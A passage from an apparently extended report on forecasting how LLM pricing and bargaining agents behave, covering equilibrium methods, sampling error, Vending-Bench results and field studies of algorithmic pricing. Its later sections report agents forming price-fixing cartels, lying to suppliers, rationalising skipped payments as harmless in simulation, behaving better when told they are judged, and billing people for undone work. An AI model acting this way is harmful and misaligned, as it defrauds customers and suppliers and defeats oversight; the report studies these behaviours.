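A small sampling error in one cell can create or remove an equilibrium, which can change the forecast completely. The next table shows how often a forecaster would reach each conclusion if the true profits were those in the example. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors in the four averages and leaves out equilibria in which firms choose at random.

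| Equilibria in the estimated table | 20 runs per cell | 70 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Both undercut (correct)** | 73% | 95% |
| **Both undercut, or both protect profit** | 12% | 2% |
| **One undercuts and the other protects profit** | 12% | 2% |
| **Both protect profit** | 2% | less than 0.1% |

With 20 runs, about one forecaster in seven would report that the high price is stable. Seventy runs is only a minimum, because the estimated gain will fall below 1 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. Each cell needs about 142 runs for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero.

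Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) found something close to this with real models in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. They ran ten open models against one another in five games, 300 times per pairing. The share of differences between models that they could detect kept rising until about 150 runs, whereas earlier research had found that about five repeats are often enough for ordinary question-answering tests.

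Forecasters can sometimes get more precise estimates from the same runs. Wellman and colleagues describe a simulated supply chain in which each run took seven hours of processor time and profits depended heavily on random demand. Adjusting each agent's profit for the demand it faced cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

It also helps to report regret, the most that any player could gain by changing its own strategy. Regret is zero in an exact equilibrium. To estimate the uncertainty in regret, the forecaster repeatedly resamples the existing runs of each cell, rebuilds the table and recalculates the regret of the original solution. Wellman and colleagues did this for a small auction with 20 runs per cell. Regret averaged 0.24 across the rebuilt tables and was below 0.72 in 95% of them. The game was simple enough for them to calculate the true regret, which was 0.01.

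Regret also matters when changing agents is costly. In the invented example, "both protect profit" has a regret of 1. If rewriting and testing a prompt costs more than the owner expects to gain by switching, the high price can last even though it isn't an exact equilibrium.

### Agents missing from the table

An equilibrium of the table is an equilibrium only among the agents tested. Suppose a third prompt, "match", tells the agent to keep its price high but quickly copy any cut. The next table, also invented, shows firm A's profit.

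| | Firm B: protect profit | Firm B: undercut | Firm B: match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A: protect profit** | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| **Firm A: undercut** | 11 | 7 | 7.5 |
| **Firm A: match** | 10 | 6.8 | 10 |

Both firms undercutting is still an equilibrium, but both firms matching is also one, because an owner who switches from "match" to "undercut" now earns 7.5 instead of 10. With one extra prompt, the forecast profit is therefore either 7 or 10, instead of only 7.

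The search in step 5 would not have found this prompt, because "match" earns 6.8 against an undercutter, less than the 7 from undercutting. It would have stopped at the low-price equilibrium. Searching against a mixture of the first two prompts would not help either, since "undercut" earns more than "match" against both of them. The procedure can confirm that an equilibrium holds against every alternative it tries, but not that it is the only equilibrium. Forecasters concerned about collusion should therefore add punishing and matching agents by hand. Wellman and colleagues also describe searches that reward a new agent for something besides its own payoff, which can lead to other equilibria.

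Adding candidate strategies doesn't always improve the forecast immediately. In a four-strategy game that Wellman and colleagues reproduce, the equilibrium of a table with only the first strategy has a regret of 3 in the full game. Adding the second strategy raises the regret to 4, and adding the third raises it to 5. It falls to zero only when the fourth is added.

*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) applied the whole loop to LLM prompts. Two agents based on Google's PaLM 2 traded fruit by message, and each could write in a calm, assertive, submissive or unspecified tone. In the first equilibrium, the submissive tone had the highest probability. The search then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", one at a time. It sampled random instructions and kept the one that earned the most, so better instructions may have gone untried.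 In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new strategy as a program, which a forecaster can read to see how it behaves.

Language models can also draft the game, but the result depends on how much of the work they do. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2025) simulated farmers who share the water of the Amu Darya river in Central Asia. They compared four methods: fixed rules, LLM farmers, games that an LLM wrote and played, and games that an expert corrected and a standard program solved. The simulated farmers behaved very differently depending on the method. In the expert-guided version, changing the payoffs, for example with a tax, shaped behaviour more effectively than telling LLM farmers to be altruistic or rational. A forecaster who lets a model write the payoff table should therefore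 check it against the actual market before solving the game.

### Agents that learn, and owners who choose again

A cell in the table contains one average profit, but an agent with memory may behave differently in its tenth month than in its first. One solution is to define each candidate partly by how the agent learns. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) did this for the two-seller logit game in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. Each candidate combined a type of starting strategy with a learning speed. Some starting strategies had colluded in training but were easy to exploit, some had colluded and were hard to exploit, and some had colluded little. They measured profits over 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

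When both sellers had a cost of 1, two Q-learning agents captured about 70% of the extra profit from collusion in one equilibrium. Both owners had chosen agents that started with exploitable strategies and learned quickly. In another equilibrium, owners randomised among candidates, and the agents captured about 50%. Luo and colleagues also found at least one collusive equilibrium among LLM agents with equal costs. Letting owners choose their agents therefore doesn't always destroy collusion, although it did with the two invented prompts.

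When the sellers' costs differed, at 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost seller chose agents that colluded little, and collusion broke down. Calvano and colleagues had found a collusion index of about 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings. Their result describes how those algorithms behave together, but a low-cost seller might not choose to use one.

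Owners can also revise their choices, which turns the selection of prompts into a repeated game. In the two-prompt example, suppose the owners review their prompts every month and follow grim trigger, with "undercut" as the punishment. The critical discount factor is

(11 − 10)/(11 − 7) = 0.25.

Almost any owner who expects to stay in business is patient enough, so the owners can sustain the high price through their choice of prompts, even if neither agent would punish a price cut itself. Each owner only has to notice that the other has changed its prompt, which it could infer from a lasting drop in the other firm's price. The equilibrium when owners choose prompts only once, with profits of 7, is then one of many possible forecasts, as in any repeated game with patient players.

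### Choosing an agent as a game

Even when each owner makes only a single choice, picking the agent that is best for them can leave everyone worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two parties who bargain over a contract through AI agents. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also add a tool for looking up market prices. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If both had used strong models without the tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23.

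Banning the tool raises the two parties' combined equilibrium payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. The first party's payoff rises by 0.72 to 4.62, while the second party, which owns the tool, loses 0.05 and earns 3.85. If these payoffs came from simulation, a forecaster would need a huge number of runs to detect the 0.05 difference and so establish that the second party would use the tool at all.

Madmon and Tennenholtz then computed the equilibria from a table of real bargaining results for 13 models in the GLEE benchmark. In the only equilibrium, the side that opened the bargaining used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other side used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11% if Gemini 1.5 Flash was excluded. If it was included, there was a second equilibrium with a lower combined payoff than with no restriction. The predicted effect of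 such a restriction therefore depends on exactly which models the platform offers. The payoffs are averages over dozens of kinds of negotiation, so the equilibrium applies to owners who pick one model for all of them.

The vendor, rather than the owner, may choose the prompt. Suppose firms from the invented two-prompt market meet at random, 80% of them rent from one vendor and 20% from another, and each vendor sets a single prompt for all its customers. If the large vendor chooses "protect profit" and the small one chooses "undercut", the large vendor's customers earn 9.2 on average and the small vendor's earn 10.2. Neither vendor will switch. If the large vendor switched to "undercut", its customers, who mostly face each other, would earn only 7. If the small vendor switched to "protect profit", its customers would earn 10. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a similar result for a prisoner's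 dilemma with two vendors: if one vendor's share is large enough, its customers do worse than the other's in every equilibrium. Three companies hold most of the market for AI agents, so a forecaster should find out who sets the default prompt.

All these calculations assume that whoever chooses an agent can identify the one with the highest payoff and wants it. Mammadli and colleagues tested several automatic methods for choosing a model each round, using only the results so far. In a game where two firms choose quantities, the best method scored 48 out of 100 on a measure that combines profit with the cost of running the model. Choosing with full knowledge of the opponent would have scored 81. An owner who learns only from its own sales may therefore reach the equilibrium slowly or not at all.

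People may also prefer an agent that earns them less. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. In different rounds, they could use an AI that recommended moves, one that commented on their plans, or one that played for them. They preferred recommendations, although they gained most on average when the AI could play for them. The evidence for that gain is not strong, because the improvement over groups without AI was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, a forecaster who counts only profits in the payoff table will miss the profit that owners will give up for control.

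### Scoring rival forecasts on new markets

A forecaster may now have three predictions for the same market, from a theoretical equilibrium, a simulation with fixed agents, and the combined method. Comparing their errors shows which is most accurate, but not how much better a forecast could be. Some outcomes vary so much by chance that even the best possible forecast would often be wrong.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore measure a model's completeness:

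completeness = (naive error − model error)/(naive error − lowest achievable error).

A score of 0 means that the model does no better than a naive rule, and 100% means that it captures everything predictable from the available information. They applied this to 16,660 choices that people made in 359 unfamiliar games, each with three possible actions. Guessing at random was wrong 66% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy model, in which players reason different numbers of steps ahead, was wrong 49% of the time. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they predicted the most common choice in earlier plays of the same game, which was wrong 41% of the time. The model's completeness was

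(0.66 − 0.49)/(0.66 − 0.41) = 68%.

A model that was wrong almost half the time still captured about two-thirds of what could be predicted from the payoffs. That share depends on the games tested. In games where one action was clearly the best reply to a random opponent, the same model captured 97%. Rival forecasts must therefore be tested on the same set of markets, which should be chosen before anyone sees how the forecasts perform.

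Fudenberg and colleagues split their data at random, so the same game could appear in both the training and test data. To score forecasts on unseen games, the forecaster has to hold back whole markets. A good naive rule is to predict the average price in the other markets. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the forecaster can observe each held-back market many times and use half of the observations to predict the rest. The observations should come from real trading where possible, because a simulation forecast will score close to 100% on observations from the sandbox that produced it, whatever happens in the real market.

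*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recommends measuring a theory's restrictiveness as well as its completeness, because a model that can fit almost any data will score well on completeness without explaining much. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes how to measure restrictiveness by testing how closely the model can fit artificial data. The theory of repeated games does badly on this measure because it allows patient sellers to sustain almost any price.

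*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring a theory that allows several outcomes by its average error over all its predictions, not just the error of the best-fitting one. For example, Calvano and colleagues found a collusion index of 0.85 for two Q-learning sellers. If we ignore random variation, a naive rule that predicts the competitive outcome, an index of 0, has a squared error of 0.72. A theorist who picks the best-fitting equilibrium afterwards has no error, so the theory's completeness, the share of the naive rule's error that it eliminates, is 100%. If the theory instead treats every index from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average squared error is 0.21 and its completeness falls to 72%. A forecaster who had committed in advance to an index of 0.5 would have scored 83%.

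## Judging whether a forecast will hold in deployment

A forecast can score well on held-back markets and still fail next month if the deployed agents or their conditions differ from those in the test. The consumer group should therefore compare its test with the real market on the models and their versions, the prompts, the mix of rivals, the ways agents can communicate, the stakes, the law, and how quickly owners can react. Equilibrium forecasts need the same checks, because a fine or a way to exchange messages changes the game being analysed.

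### Models and versions

The best record of how behaviour changes between versions comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. Several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers and setting their own prices. They can email, trade with and pay one another, so unlike the GPT-4 sellers that Fish and colleagues tested, they can openly agree on a price.

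Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, a fan site. In late May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had colluded in every game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

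| Claude model | Arena rivals | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.6** | Three, including Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Organised a cartel with all three |
| **Opus 4.8** | Included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| **Fable 5** | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | The only model to propose any, in five games |
| **Opus 5** | GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
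| **Opus 5.5** | GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

Some of these differences are more likely than others to be due to chance. In a separate set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten. The drop from six games out of six to none out of four would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. The rivals also changed between those two sets of games, so the model may not account for the whole drop. However, the thirty rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 had opportunities and turned them down.

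A forecaster who tested Opus 5 in July and expected the next version to collude would have been wrong by September. The results across versions also don't follow a trend that anyone could have extrapolated. An equilibrium forecast would have stayed the same from one version to the next, because the simulated costs, customers and email changed little.

A model that stops colluding may still lie. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. In another, it claimed discounts that its supplier had refused to give, and the new supplier matched them. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had plainly made the number up. A bargaining forecast based on the agent's real alternatives would have missed the matched discounts, because in theory a supplier should give little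 weight to a quote it can't check. A real supplier might ask to see an invoice before matching a quoted price.

### Instructions and real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people and belongings, and had secretly chosen one of them as real. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

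Every agent in the real market and in one of the others used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the remaining two markets, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all 782 deals, where the average price was about $20, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. This comparison comes from the two mixed markets. Nobody carried out the deals in those markets, but the participants didn't know which market was real until after they had rated the results.

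Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Items from sellers who asked for tough bargaining were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and buyers who asked for it paid $0.56 more per item (p = 0.778). Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

This seems to contradict the sandbox evidence that prompts matter, such as Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments and Imas and colleagues' car negotiations. The instructions may have changed the agents' tone but not their goal, as in Anthropic's book market. Another possible reason is that Anthropic reduced each prompt to a yes or a no, by having Claude read the interview and judge whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining.

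The asking prices also complicate the comparison. Aggressive sellers asked for about $26 more on average, and the items they sold went for roughly $6 more. Almost all of that $6 difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the asking price. But sellers also gave their agents the asking price as an instruction, and unless the aggressive sellers owned more valuable things, that instruction may have raised the sale price even though the request to be tough did not.

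The null result is also imprecise. The estimate for aggressive buyers has a 95% interval from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 saving from having Opus as a buyer, so the data can't rule out that tough instructions help a buyer as much as a better model does. The market may also have weakened the effect, because with more than 500 items on offer, an agent facing a stubborn buyer could often sell to someone else, while the two sides in a sandbox negotiation usually have only each other.

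A forecaster should copy the deployed prompt's price limits as carefully as its goal. If the limits are unknown, the forecaster should vary them before varying the prompt's tone.

### The mix of rivals

In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The gap is more than twice the $2.45 advantage that Anthropic estimated for Opus buyers on the same items, so much of it is probably due to the pairs trading different items. A forecaster who used the raw averages would exaggerate how much a weaker buyer overpays.

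Solo tests leave out rivals. In Vending-Bench 2, the solo version of the simulation, a single agent starts with $500 and tries to end the year with as much money as possible. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows that Opus 5 finished with $11,182 on average. Press reports have confused this figure with its results against competitors. TechFeed relays an article whose headline says Opus 5 won by colluding with its rivals, but its own figures put Opus 5 second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

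| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| **Grok 4.7** | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Using an agent's solo balance to predict its balance after a year alongside competitors would have given a figure 14% to 60% too high. The solo ranking is a little more useful, since GPT-6 Sol finished well ahead both alone and in its Arena games. But Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when alone and less when they competed, and the same happened to Grok 4.7 against Opus 5.5. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Opus 5's solo average has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

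### Channels of communication

The Arena agents used email to agree on prices and to complain when a rival broke the agreement. In one game with Opus 5, every agent was buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) recounts that the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it.

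The agreement was so fragile because matching a lower price is not enough to deter cheating. Suppose that all three agents sell the same drink and that customers always choose the cheapest, as they almost always do in the Arena. At $2.15, each agent earns $0.65 on a third of the sales, or about $0.217 per customer. An agent that alone charges $2.14 earns $0.64 from every customer. If the others match its price the next day, each agent then earns $0.213 per customer. The agent that cheated gains $0.423 per customer on the first day and loses a third of a cent per customer on each day after that, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain.

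If the game had no known end, a threat to drop the price to cost would be enough to sustain an agreement. The critical discount factor would be (0.64 − 0.217)/0.64 = 0.66, and agents that value each day's profit almost equally are far more patient than that. But the Arena lasts one year, so backward induction predicts that no agreement should hold, even on the first day. Equilibrium analysis therefore explains the agents' cheating better than it explains why they kept making agreements.

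It also doesn't predict which agent will cheat. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its games, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts would be easier to compare if we knew how many truces each agent had joined.

A forecaster should not use the Arena's cartel rates for real shops whose agents can't contact each other. If the agents can, a sandbox without messages leaves out the easiest way to reach a high price. The amount of communication may matter too. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so part of its higher cartel rate may come from talking more. But Andon Labs found that coordination also made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's emails as of Opus 4.8's.

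### Real stakes and simulation awareness

An agent may behave differently in a simulated market than in one where it thinks real people will pay. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices. If Arena agents misbehave because they recognize that nobody will be hurt, they would collude less in deployment.

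Andon Labs accepts that awareness of being in a simulation often helps Fable 5 rationalise what it does, but notes that the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to get it to. An agent that thought nothing in the simulation mattered should have committed the fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 is more likely to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect than wrongs that do serious harm.

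That reply shows that awareness can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. Training may have given Fable 5 a strong aversion to fraud and a weak one to price-fixing, and believing the customers are imaginary might overcome only the weak one. Awareness can also reduce collusion. In one case Andon Labs describes, Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices with a rival because it thought this was probably against the simulation's rules.

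Results from a later model show that recognising a test can also distort profit forecasts. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 recalled from a paper about the benchmark that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it bargained poorly and paid 40% more for the same goods. It finished its solo runs with an average of $9,628, in twelfth place. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to caution. Still, a forecaster would have been testing an agent that knew more about demand and trusted its suppliers less than an agent in a real shop would.

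Agents with real money have also behaved badly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers immediately voided the invoices. This makes it less likely that misconduct will vanish outside simulations, but an agent can mistake a real task for a test. These agents also had no obvious rivals to collude with, and they earned no revenue, so the experiment provides no evidence about prices.

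Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI-run businesses compete in the real world. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that in the first round, three models each ran five businesses for 77 hours with $1,000 per business, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had turned $500 into about $15,500 in the solo vending simulation. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including length, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat simulated profits as a forecast of real ones.

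Researchers could measure the effect of simulation awareness by running the same Arena game with three versions of the prompt. In one they would tell the agents that the customers are simulated and nobody can lose money, in another that the test measures their conduct, and in the third they would add nothing. The first two need to be separate because they could have opposite effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line about measuring behaviour to a task where models could cheat. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, but it suggests that some models behave better when they think someone is judging them.

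More cartels in the first version than in the third would support the argument that agents collude because they think the market is fake. Detecting a difference as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would take roughly two dozen games per version. The researchers would then need to run the same agents with real machines and paying customers, since a prompt can't guarantee what an agent believes. One company could own all the machines, so that the agents would not be fixing prices between independent firms. If the cartel rate stayed the same with real customers, the belief that the market is fake would not explain much of the collusion.

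### Legal constraints

A sandbox in which breaking the law has no consequences will probably overstate how much agents will collude when their owners could be fined. The Arena agents could report one another to management, but management always replied that it might or might not act, and it never did. TechRepublic notes that an agent in this position may learn that complaints change nothing. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

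The size of a forecast's error depends on what the agents experience in deployment. A fine that an owner pays two years later won't change the behavior of an agent that never hears about it, unless the owner rewrites the prompt or adds a check on messages. In experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a program that fined agents during the game sharply reduced severe collusion, while a written ban had almost no effect. Forecasters should therefore simulate the controls that owners actually use.

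Email between agents also leaves a record, unlike tacit collusion. An owner who scans outgoing messages for price proposals could prevent an Arena-style cartel. But the agents might then keep prices high without messages, as sellers did in many of the pricing experiments. A test of the scanner should therefore measure the prices customers pay, not just the number of suspicious emails.

### How soon owners react

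A sandbox with fixed agents is a reliable guide to deployment only until owners change their agents. Owners may take longer to do so than an equilibrium analysis assumes, because they may not know that they have a worse agent. Project Deal participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whether Opus or Haiku had represented them (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic found no significant preference, but with so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be between about 40% and 80%.

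Profit figures may not help shop owners much. Suppose a worse agent costs a grinder shop $200 a week, and the shop's weekly profit normally varies with a standard deviation of $600. The owner would need about 72 weeks of figures from before the change of agent and 72 from after it for the loss to be twice its standard error. The owner could detect the difference much sooner by running two agents side by side, as Anthropic did. An overnight fall in sales to zero, like that of Opus's water sales in the Arena, would be obvious without statistics.

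### Field evidence from older pricing software

The best field evidence so far comes from pricing software that predates LLM agents. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. Because a station might adopt the software when local conditions were already changing, they also used whether the brand's headquarters had adopted it, which is less likely to depend on any one local market.

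Stations without a local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting pricing software. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted it, by 28% according to a 2020 version of the study. The increase took about a year to appear. If the software had raised margins only by estimating demand better, the stations without competitors should have benefited too. The result fits the prediction that sellers need to respond to each other to sustain high prices. It doesn't show whether the software had learned to punish price cuts or had only failed to find profitable ones. Researchers face the same ambiguity with Q-learning.

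On Amazon, many sellers use programs that automatically undercut the lowest price. Musolff (2022), in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion*, found that some of these programs regularly raise the price again to coax competitors into raising theirs. As a result, prices fall gradually and then jump, in a cycle much like the one Klein found among Q-learning sellers. Such cycles therefore happen in real markets, and a forecast of one steady price would miss them. But sellers can choose these rules themselves, so the cycles don't show that algorithms discovered the strategy.

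Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Pricing*, studied firms in many industries and inferred that a firm was adopting AI pricing if it advertised jobs that required AI skills and mentioned pricing. Adopters' markups, sales and employment grew faster than those of other firms. The researchers explain this with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to learn about demand, which involves no collusion. Larger and more productive firms were also more likely to adopt, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. Higher markups after adoption are therefore consistent with several forecasts. The petrol study can distinguish between some of them because it compares stations with and without competitors.

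None of these studies shows how LLM agents will behave. The older programs mostly follow fixed rules or learn from sales and prices. LLM agents can also negotiate by email, rewording an instruction can change their strategy, and a new version can replace them every few months. At the petrol stations, no effect appeared for a year, which is longer than the whole series from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5. The closest equivalent for LLM agents would be a staggered rollout across many local markets, comparing markets where neither shop, one shop or both shops use an agent. Researchers would need each shop's adoption date and a log of every later change to the model or prompt. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of a rival's adoption.
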